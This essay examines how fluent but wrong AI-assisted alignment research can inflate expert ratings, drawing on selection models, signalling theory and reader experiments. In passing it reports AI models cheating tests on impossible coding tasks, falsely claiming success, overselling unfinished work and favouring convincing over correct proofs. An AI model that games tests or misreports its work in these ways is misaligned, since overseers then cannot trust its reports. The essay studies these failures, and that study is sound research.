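# Persuasive but wrong AI research output and inflated expert ratings

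## What expert ratings measure when research cannot be checked

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One branch, alignment research, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to find out whether they do. Researchers in the field now use AI tools to propose ideas, run experiments and write up results. These tools write fluently even when the research is wrong, and much of the field has no known correct answers to check results against, so experts read and rate the work instead. If experts overrate AI-assisted work more than other work, estimates of AI's benefit to safety research based on their ratings will be too high.

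An answer key, or *ground truth*, is an independent way to find out whether a piece of research is right, such as a proof check, an experiment or a later outcome.

### Three results and what could check them

Some kinds of research have more ground truth than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples across this range in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). One of his empirical examples is a result by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Anyone with the data can repeat the training, train another copy on secure code for comparison, and count the bad answers.

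Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model from a mass of unlabelled numbers. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps behind several behaviours. In one case, the model worked backward to a false answer while its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. If such an explanation is right, changing the internal component it describes should change the output in a particular way. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by making such changes. Without an intervention like theirs, an interpretability claim rests on interpreting correlations.

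Carlsmith defines research as conceptual when people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include a paper by Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who argued that training could produce a model that runs its own optimization process, aimed at a goal other than the one its developers intended. A proof checker could help if someone turned the argument into a theorem, and later events may show whether it is right, but until then people can only think and argue about it. Relativity falls outside the definition, despite its bold ideas, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

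Even empirical alignment research is harder to check than it looks. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model will take harmful actions once people rely on it, but they cannot safely deploy the model to find out. Researchers therefore measure proxies, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. These proxies include honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internals. Rerunning an experiment can confirm the proxy result, but researchers must still judge what that result implies about the next, more capable model.

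Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Those physicists were experts and largely agreed with one another, so agreement among raters on such tasks is weak evidence that the raters are right.

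### What a rating form asks

Researchers use expert ratings when ground truth is missing, and also when it exists but takes too much work to obtain. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Each idea took 103 hours on average to carry out, while reviewing a finished project took 52.5 minutes. Ratings of the AI ideas fell more after execution than ratings of the human ideas did.

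Their review form is a good example because it resembles the forms that AI conferences use. Reviewers score novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, and justify each score in a few sentences. Novelty and excitement have no direct bearing on whether the work is right, since a false result can be very exciting. Effectiveness is how well the method did against established alternatives in the reported experiments. Soundness comes closest to correctness. It covers whether the technical details are correct and whether the experiments can really test the hypothesis, and a 6 means that the method is generally correct, with minor weaknesses.

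An overall score of 6 means the work is marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference, and a 7 means it would be accepted. A reviewer who gives a 7 is therefore partly predicting what other reviewers would think.

Si and colleagues gave their reviewers the code as well as the paper. In one item on the form, reviewers say how easy they expect it to be for someone else to reproduce the experiments, but the form does not require them to try it themselves.

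That leaves room for mistakes that reading alone will not catch. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of tests for AI research systems, distinguishes whether work looks plausible from whether it is correct under specified checks. It describes a benchmark, AstaBench, that compares AI agents' reports with the code and files behind them. In 16% of the assessments of individual criteria, the paper appeared to meet the criterion but the code or files contradicted this. On another benchmark, MLR-Bench, the coding agent Claude Code produced unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. In both cases the decisive evidence was outside the paper, but neither figure shows how often a human expert would have missed the problem.

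### Inflation, false passes and speedup

*Polish* means fluency, confident tone, structure, length and formatting, all of which can change while the research stays the same. *Rating inflation* is the amount by which an expert's rating exceeds the rating they would give if they knew the work's errors. Nobody can measure it from the review alone, because someone has to find the errors first.

When reviewers give a verdict instead of a score, the matching quantity is the *false pass rate*, the share of wrong outputs that they accept as right. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose reviewers see 100 write-ups, 20 of them wrong, and accept 72 of the sound ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The false pass rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 accepted write-ups, or 10%, are wrong.

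*Differential inflation* is rating inflation that is larger for AI-assisted work than for unassisted work. It matters when people use expert ratings to estimate how much AI speeds up research. *True speedup* is the amount of sound research per unit of researcher time with AI, divided by the same quantity without AI. *Measured speedup* is the same ratio, but it counts research that experts rate as good, whether or not it is sound. Differential inflation makes measured speedup higher than true speedup.

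The way developers train AI tools gives some reason to expect polished output from them in particular. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements about which of a language model's answers are better, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people preferred. They train a second language model, called a reward model, on those judgements so that it can give any answer a single score. The reward model acts as a stand-in for the human judges, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) puts it, so developers don't have to ask people about every new answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the preference stage of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert also describes the score as at best a proxy for what developers want, and says that optimising too hard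 for it can backfire.

### A deception feature that fails its control

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a language model represents deception. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The researcher uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of components, called features, only a few of which are active on any given text. People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The researcher collects 100 answers in which the model follows instructions to conceal a product fault from a customer, and 100 in which it answers frankly. One feature is active in 91 of the concealing answers and 6 of the frank ones.

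An AI assistant turns this into a paper about a "deception feature". The paper has a clean chart, a tidy survey of earlier work, a paragraph on limitations and a calm discussion of how companies could monitor the feature in their products.

The reviewer spends fifty minutes on the paper and sees that the numbers in the text match the chart and that the difference between 91 and 6 is large. The sample texts all involve concealment, and the argument has no obvious gap between evidence and conclusion. The reviewer gives the paper 7 for soundness and 7 overall.

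The reviewer cannot see the result of an experiment that nobody ran. The concealing answers share phrases like "between us" and "no need to mention". If a few of these were inserted into the frank answers, the feature would become active in 84 of them. If the concealing answers were rewritten without the phrases but with the lies intact, it would be active in only 11. The feature therefore tracks talk of secrecy. Every number in the paper is correct, but its finding, the label it gives the feature, is wrong. A reviewer who knew this would have given a 3 overall, so the rating is inflated by 4 points.

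The paper's polish did not cause the error, but it may have made the missing experiment harder to notice. Readers may be less likely to ask about other wordings when a paper looks finished than when they see rough notes with a graph and a question mark. This case is invented, so it cannot test that hypothesis.

This error does occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran much the same control on supposed reasoning features. They selected the features as earlier researchers had, by comparing reasoning text with other text, and then inserted a few words associated with the features into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. They then used a language model to search for counterexamples to the rest, and found no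 feature that robustly tracked reasoning, by a definition they admit is strict. Deception labels have also performed poorly. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results from a game that rewards lying, in which features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while language models lied.

A reviewer could not have relied on the usual quality scores either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed key parts at or near random values. The altered versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similarly close scores for trained language models and models with random weights,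 which have learned nothing.

Some features still work after controlling for wording, so the control is a fair test, but researchers have to run it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes autoencoders that work on chunks of text instead of single words or word fragments. With the verbal cues removed, one of them still detected 66% of passages in which the writer backtracks, compared with under 5% for word-level autoencoders.

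Deception is a further difficulty because nothing can yet confirm that the label is right, even though the control can show that it is wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that lies when instructed to may only be playing a part. A prompt may even change what the model takes to be true, so a false statement could be honest. This problem already affects the 100 concealing answers in the example.

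### Noise, common inflation and differential inflation

People who distrust expert ratings often point to how much experts disagree. For a comparison between AI-assisted and unassisted work, disagreement is the least of the trouble. A rating is roughly the sum of three parts:

rating = deserved rating + inflation + noise

Take the average for each group of papers and subtract:

difference in ratings = difference in deserved ratings + difference in inflation + leftover noise

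Suppose AI-assisted and unassisted papers both deserve a 5 on average. Noise is the random error in their ratings, such as the error from a tired or unusually harsh reviewer. It affects both groups equally and averages out as ratings accumulate. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) show the same for medical trials in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*. Random error in the outcome doesn't bias the estimated effect of a treatment, but it makes a trial of a given size more likely to miss a real effect, so it calls for a larger sample.

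Inflation that raises both groups' ratings equally does not change the difference between their averages. Reviewers who never rerun experiments may overrate everything by a point, so two groups that both deserve a 5 would average 6, and the difference would still be zero. Equal inflation can still distort other comparisons. If the groups deserve 6 and 4, an extra point each leaves the difference at 2 but shrinks the ratio from 1.5 to 1.4. Pass rates can be distorted too, since the same one-point shift may lift many papers over the pass mark in one group and few in the other.

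With differential inflation, where reviewers overrate one group of papers more than the other, subtracting the average ratings no longer cancels the error. If both groups deserve a 5, but reviewers overrate the AI-assisted papers by 2 points and the unassisted ones by half a point, the averages are 7 and 5.5, a gap of 1.5 points between groups of equal quality. Adding reviewers makes this worse in a sense, because the averages become more precise without becoming more accurate. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* reports simulations of trials in which participants report what they eat. When the error was differential, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only between 0.6% and 89.8% of the time, and the bias could make the effect look smaller or larger than it was. Ratings could also err in either direction, since reviewers who recognise AI prose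 and dislike it might mark the work down.

The standard defence in trials is blinding. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Food Safety Authority, calls it essential that investigators assess outcomes without knowing who received which treatment. Reviewers can also work without knowing whether AI helped, which removes any effect of that knowledge on their ratings. Blinding does not remove the effect of polished writing, because reviewers still have to read the text.

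## Why errors that reach a reviewer tend to be convincing ones

By the time a reviewer reads a piece of AI-assisted research, earlier checks have removed some of its errors. Developers trained the model on human judgements, the tool may have reviewed its own draft, and the researcher who used it has usually read the result. These steps remove errors that were noticed, so the ones left are mostly the kind that people miss, and the reviewer may miss them too.

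A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 wrong papers have one error each, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and any check, including the reviewer's, catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A reviewer who got all 100 papers would pass 24 of them. If an earlier check screened the papers first, the reviewer would get only 24 wrong papers, 8 with obvious errors and 16 with subtle ones, and would pass about 14. The earlier check therefore reduces the number of wrong papers that get through from 24 to about 14, but it raises the share of wrong papers the reviewer sees and passes from 24% to 57%.

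Human research goes through filters too, so filtering alone doesn't make AI-assisted work worse. The argument that the two differ comes mainly from Bowkis and colleagues.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors that reach a reviewer tend to be convincing, all of which apply even if the AI has no hidden agenda. The most important is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback pushes a model towards output that looks right to human judges. On tasks with clear standards of correctness, such as proofs, output that looks right usually is right. On tasks that are hard to supervise, it often isn't, so training also rewards wrong answers that judges mistake for correct ones. Human researchers also want approval, and their careers depend on it, but each judgement doesn't directly modify their brains the way training modifies a model. Experiments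 on models trained for human approval can test this prediction about the effects of training.

AI tools may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would think to check for it. This reason seems weaker than the first, since a strange mistake can also be easy to notice.

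A third reason is that future systems may use concepts in their arguments that no human reviewer can follow. The fourth, the volume of output, already applies. Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress. They report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that the agents wrote more notes within the first day of one run than the two could read in a week, and that a full review of a few weeks' output would take months. Even at the normal pace, reviewers in controlled trials that the paper cites found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts.

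Finally, outputs from the same model tend to share errors. This matters when someone combines many papers into one judgement, such as whether the next model is safe to release. If *n* equally uncertain estimates have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten papers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent papers. AI reviewers have the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes.

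In most sciences, later work exposes what reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues grant that physics recovered from many bad judgements this way. They doubt that alignment can rely on it, because the release of a dangerous model may be what exposes the error.

It is less clear how much of this happens now. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that models oversell unfinished work, and company tests on impossible coding tasks. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The Purdue results are more encouraging. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked, and a proof assistant, a program that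 checks every step of a proof, had confirmed several results. But their fields were optimization theory and physical science, where much more of the work can be checked this way.

An AI may screen papers before a human reviewer sees them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a loop in which research systems learn to write what automated reviewers reward. Some automated reviewers flag a problem with a paper's integrity and still score it high enough for acceptance. A human who reads only the papers that pass such a screen sees a sample selected by what the AI rewards.

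### What selection does to ratings

A small model makes the argument more exact. Write the rating of an output as

*R* = *Q* + *P*

where *Q* is its true quality and *P* is its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that moves the rating. *P* is the rating inflation of that one output, plus any luck with the reviewer. Both quantities follow bell curves centred on zero. The standard deviation of *Q* is 1, which sets the unit; that of *P* is *s*; and the correlation between them is *ρ*.

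Somebody now picks an output because its rating is high. On average, the part of its rating that reflects real quality is the covariance of *Q* and *R* divided by the variance of *R*:

real share = (1 + *ρs*) / (1 + 2*ρs* + *s*²)

If persuasiveness varies as much as quality and is uncorrelated with it (*s* = 1, *ρ* = 0), the share is one half. On average, the best-rated of 10 outputs then has a rating of 2.18 and a quality of 1.09. With 100 outputs, the rating is 3.55 and the quality 1.77. Choosing from more outputs finds better work, but it also widens the gap between rating and quality from 1.09 to 1.77.

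The table gives the same figures for other values of *s*, with *ρ* still at zero.

| Spread of persuasiveness (*s*) | Best of 10: rating | Best of 10: quality | Best of 100: rating | Best of 100: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

The table's columns are more worrying than its rows, because the winner's rating rises and its quality falls as persuasiveness varies more. Suppose unassisted drafts have *s* = 0.5, AI-assisted drafts have *s* = 1, and a team picks the best of 10 from each. Reviewers rate the AI-assisted winner higher (2.18 vs. 1.72), although its quality is lower (1.09 vs. 1.38). AI makes drafts easier to produce, so a fairer comparison may be the best of 100 AI-assisted drafts against the best of 10 unassisted ones. The AI-assisted winner is then better by 0.4, but reviewers rate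 it 1.8 higher.

Random noise also inflates the ratings of the highest-rated outputs. Noise averages out when large groups are compared, but not among the top outputs, because they were selected partly for having lucky ratings.

In this model, picking higher-rated work lowers the quality of what is picked only if *ρs* is below −1. The fraction's denominator is a variance, so it is positive, and the share is negative only if the numerator, 1 + *ρs*, is negative. Since a correlation can't go below −1, persuasiveness must vary more than quality and also be negatively correlated with it. At *ρ* = −0.5, for example, *s* must exceed 2. A negative correlation is possible, for instance if honest hedging reads worse than overclaiming, but one that strong would be surprising.

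This conclusion depends on the assumption that quality and persuasiveness follow bell curves. If a few outputs were extremely persuasive and quality had no such extremes, very hard selection would mostly pick those outputs, and the winner's quality would fall back towards the average. Nobody knows the shape of these distributions for alignment research, or the values of *s* and *ρ*. A reader who did know them could discount the ratings accordingly.

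### When polish stops costing anything

Persuasiveness and quality used to be positively correlated. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an observer can infer something about a person's ability from an act that is easier for able people than for others. A clear structure and a thorough survey of earlier work used to take weeks, and they came more easily to someone who understood the subject, so giving some credit for polish was a decent shortcut for a busy reviewer.

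*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models what happens when exaggeration takes less effort, using the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters to an employer. A weak letter takes no effort and a strong one takes 4 units, and the professor is tempted to write strong letters for ordinary students too. When neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the employer acts on two in three strong letters. If an AI assistant cuts the effort from 4 units to 1, the employer acts on only one in six. The less effort it takes to exaggerate, the more often the employer has to ignore strong letters to keep exaggeration from being worthwhile. The professor also ends up worse off, because there is no way to promise not to use the assistant.

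Nobody fools the employer in this example. Similarly, a reader who knows that polish takes no effort stops giving it weight, and ratings then become less informative without becoming too high on average. But ratings are inflated while readers still give polish its old weight. So if the signalling argument is right, there will be a period of inflated ratings, and its length will depend on how fast readers learn.

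Employers of freelance workers seem to have learned quickly to give less weight to well-tailored proposals once language models could write them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI cover-letter tool that the same platform gave to some of its workers. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks immediately fell by 52%, and the drop was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories instead.

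Losing that information still made hiring worse. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Reviewers may adjust more slowly than employers, because an employer finds out fairly soon whether the website works, while someone who reviews a paper on the inner workings of a language model may never find out whether the paper was right. This is only an inference, but researchers can test it more directly with preprints by comparing how complex a paper's writing is with how the paper fares.

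AI help doesn't always make writing less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, models a pitch as the sum of effort, expertise, a boost from AI and noise, which is close to *R* = *Q* + *P*. The effect of AI in this model depends on whether experts or novices get the larger boost. In the paper's experiments with job applicants and entrepreneurs, novices gained slightly more, and evaluators' errors in judging expertise rose by 4% to 9%. Among people from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more and the judgements improved. AI editing may similarly help reviewers see a good research result that clumsy English had hidden.

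Readers can also discount improvements in writing. In the field experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved the weaker applicants' cover letters most, but this did not get them more interviews. The gains were in standard passages to which recruiters gave little weight.

The selection model can represent both parts of this argument. If polish no longer tracks quality, *ρ* falls. With *s* = 1, a fall from 0.5 to 0 lowers the quality of the best-rated of 10 outputs from 1.33 to 1.09. A rise in the average level of polish must be treated separately, because the model centres *P* on zero. If reviewers still give credit for polish, that rise adds roughly the same amount to the rating of every AI-assisted paper, which is differential inflation even without selection.

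### Slop as a danger in its own right

Some alignment researchers think that convincing but wrong research is among the main ways AI could end in catastrophe. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes a company that builds an AI good enough to speed up research and asks it how to ensure the safety of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer without building the dangerous system, so it believes the answer and goes ahead. This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone on purpose.

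Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help. Wentworth expects arguments that satisfy the team but have fatal loopholes, because a search will find an argument that sounds good to these researchers well before it finds a solution.

Stopping at the first attempt that passes review is worse than picking the best of 100. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 attempt in 100 at a hard problem is right and 4 are wrong but convincing. The team rejects 95 of the 99 wrong attempts, so its false pass rate is only 4%, but four out of five solutions it accepts are wrong. Running more attempts doesn't change that, because the search ends as soon as something passes.

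Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, described slop from a user's perspective in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Demski would give a model a technical problem and get back a plausible-looking proof that, in one of its steps, assumed what it was meant to prove. With newer models, the errors took longer to find. Demski had expected a model fluent in the relevant mathematics to write mostly valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, the models reached the conclusion through an invalid step, which Demski described as a preference for "convincingness over correctness".

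Demski's complaint about mathematics is now out of date. As a fallback test, the post proposed asking the model for a machine-checkable version of the proof and counting it as a failure if none comes. Models now pass that test on research problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how, in September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in the proof assistant Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Most conceptual alignment research produces nothing that Lean can check, so this success does little to address Wentworth's worry.

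Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objected to the whole framing in the comments under Demski's post. He thinks an AI that produces slop is simply one that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, he sees no reason to expect its ideas for improving itself to be any better. He argues instead that building a safe superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence, partly because the second allows trial and error, so people will manage the second first. Early AI might fail to solve the safety problem by giving a convincing wrong answer, by saying "I don't know" or by being misaligned, and he thinks it hardly matters which. People can also convince themselves, without any help from AI, that they have solved alignment.

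Demski replied that the speed of testing makes the difference. A company can quickly try an idea for improving an AI and drop it if nothing improves, so bad ideas with short-term effects do little harm. Ideas whose effects take years to show can't be tested and dropped so quickly. Demski also described a developer who thought an AI app-building tool was like magic but grew steadily less excited over the next few hours, apparently because the tool worked best on the simple examples people try first. Demski expects that with better tools, the disappointment will take months or years.

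The way an AI fails matters a great deal for measuring research speed, even though Byrnes may well be right about where the danger comes from. If an AI answers "I don't know", the researcher loses some time and the expert ratings show no progress, whereas a convincing wrong answer wastes at least as much time but appears in the ratings as progress.

### How much of alignment research has a check

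Carlsmith is more hopeful, because people can check much of alignment research against something other than a reader's impression. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest kind, which he calls "number go up", they check whether a metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the interpretation fits the data. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, and he agrees that humanity's record at it is weak.

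Carlsmith puts most empirical alignment research under normal science, next to biology and physics. Those fields have made steady progress without simple metrics, which he credits to repeated contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter everything inside a model and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Companies also want AI that can do good biology, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

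He therefore plans to use AI first for research that experiments can check, to do a great deal of it, and to aim much of it at finding better ways to evaluate research that experiments can't check. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

Carlsmith also points out that reviewers usually judge the source along with the work. An investigator believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Reviewers of human research constantly rely on similar knowledge about the source, since they have reason to think a colleague was trying to get the answer right. They have less reason to think this of an AI tool, so the same paper may deserve less trust when an AI wrote it.

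Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. Both think that experiments can check claims about today's models, but that judging whether the next model is safe goes beyond any experiment. Carlsmith says this judgement is at least partly conceptual. He expects that humans can do most of the conceptual work needed at first, whereas Bowkis and colleagues think that even tasks that look purely empirical involve judgement calls, such as what to test for and how to present the results. The invented deception feature was an empirical result too, and Carlsmith's checks would have caught its wrong label only if somebody had thought to rewrite the texts.

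### What would change their minds

Both sides propose similar tests, using questions whose answers the organisers know and the AI doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, and tasks that a specialist can judge easily but an outsider can't. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reproduce them. For conceptual work, experimenters could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed.

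If reviewers with equal time caught errors in AI-written papers as often as in human papers, that would count against the claim that AI errors are harder to spot. The test would have to use errors that survived the usual checks, because planted errors haven't gone through the selection that the argument is about. Carlsmith would have to partly revise his position if experts with AI help still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on the held-out questions, or if empirical alignment papers that reviewers had accepted kept failing simple controls.

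Demski's position makes a fairly specific prediction about model behaviour, so it would count against that position if a model regularly stopped and reported that it had no proof, or gave valid steps that fell short of the conclusion. An experiment is less likely to change Wentworth's mind, because one of the failures described in *The Case Against AI Control Research* is a researcher who builds a test for slop and ends up measuring something else. More persuasive evidence would be a series of AI answers that nobody could check at the time and that later turned out to be right, including some that the researchers hadn't wanted to hear.

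For Byrnes, the test is whether AI keeps producing slop, work that is convincing but wrong, as it becomes more capable. If slop is only a result of weak AI, its share of the work people can't check should shrink as AI gets better at the work they can check. If that share stays the same while the checkable work keeps improving, Demski has found a separate problem. The mathematics of 2026 provides evidence only about the checkable work.

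## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

Polish can inflate ratings only if readers judge research partly by its presentation. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning readers to a more or less polished version of the same work. If the content is the same, any systematic difference in ratings comes from the presentation. Most of the experiments on experts come from teaching, management and economics, and some are decades older than AI writing tools. The experiments on AI text mostly used lay readers.

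### The Dr. Fox lecture

In the best-known early case, from 1970, an actor gave a group of American university teachers a lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. The organisers introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behaviour. The script was full of invented terms, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. Two more groups saw the lecture on film, and Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the results in 1973. Armstrong (1980) reports in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that the 55 listeners found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

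The design was weak. Nobody heard the actor give a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense in a flat voice, so there was nothing to compare the ratings with. The researchers also didn't test whether the listeners had learned anything. The listeners came from fields like psychiatry and social work, so probably few of them knew any game theory.

Strømsø's *Forførende entusiasme* (2016) reviews forty years of follow-ups, some of them much better. In 1975 Ware and Williams recorded the same actor giving six versions of a medical lecture, with three levels of content and either a lively or a dull delivery. According to an abstract reprinted in Discover magazine, 207 students rated the lively lectures higher, and their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. But the students also did better on a test after the lively lectures, so those lectures may have deserved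 some of their higher ratings.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and added a question about whether they had learned anything. The ratings were high again. Most students said they had learned nothing new, although Strømsø points out that about 30% thought they had. Viewers who knew some game theory called the content meaningless but still found Dr. Fox entertaining. So a high overall rating doesn't always mean the audience believed what it heard, and adding a more specific question to the form can show the difference.

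### Economists and edited papers

For research papers, the best evidence comes from Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. One professional editor improved the structure of each paper and a second polished the sentences, which took them about six hours in total. The students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning. Eighteen writing experts scored the writing of the edited papers 1.22 points higher than that of the originals on a scale from 0 to 10.

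Thirty economists, all with PhDs and experience as referees, then each judged five edited papers and five different papers in their original form. They didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

The economists rated the overall quality of the edited papers 0.4 points higher, or 0.2 standard deviations. The average chance they gave of accepting a paper for a conference rose from 59% to 67%, and the average chance they gave of its publication in a good journal rose from 33% to about 37%. These estimates are rough because there were only 30 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on quality runs from about 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

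The economists scored the writing only about 0.4 points higher, a third of the improvement that the writing experts saw. They scored the paper as a whole higher by about the same amount. Polish may therefore affect a rating even when reviewers barely notice it, which would make it hard for them to correct for.

The gains were 0.29 standard deviations for the half of the papers that were originally worse written and 0.12 for the better-written half. That difference is well within what chance could produce, so it only weakly suggests that AI editing raises ratings less for researchers who already write well.

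Besides making the papers clearer, the editors followed a guideline to remove needless hedging, such as "fairly" and "I would argue", while keeping qualifications that readers need. The edited papers may therefore have sounded more confident, and the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from that of clarity. AI editing often makes text both clearer and more confident, and it takes minutes instead of six hours.

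### Plain prose and a meaningless equation

An older experiment found the opposite. Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers, one of them his own, in simpler language. He also made harder-to-read versions of two. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, each read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals 4.1.

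Armstrong took this as modest support for the idea that academics gain prestige by being hard to understand. His figures don't quite fit that idea, because the professors marked down the easy versions but also scored the two hard versions slightly below the originals. More than half of the total gap comes from one passage, which scored 2.9 in its easy version and 4.6 in the original.

The two experiments' results may be compatible. Armstrong's easy passages may no longer have sounded like research, because they were much simpler than even the most readable management journals. The editors in New Zealand lowered the reading level of the introductions only slightly, from 15.3 to 14.7 years of schooling. Perhaps readers reward text that resembles good work in their field. If so, the experiment by Feld and colleagues is the better guide to the effect of AI tools, which usually write fluent academic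 prose.

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) added something that readers should have distrusted, which neither of the previous two experiments did. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. He asked them to rate two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation whose symbols matched nothing in the abstract.

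On average, the equation raised a rating by 4.7 points. The effect depended heavily on the reader's training:

| Field of degree | Readers | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Experience reading papers didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the readers impressed by the equation included those whose fields were closest to the research. Knowing enough mathematics to see that the equation was out of place seems to have helped, although people with science degrees may differ from the other readers in more than their knowledge of mathematics.

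The added sentence did change the content slightly, since it claimed that the researchers had developed a model. Readers who missed the mismatch may have given credit for extra work they thought the researchers had done. They would still have been mistaken, and readers are likely to make the same mistake when an AI tool adds an unnecessary formal section to a paper.

### What makes AI answers convincing

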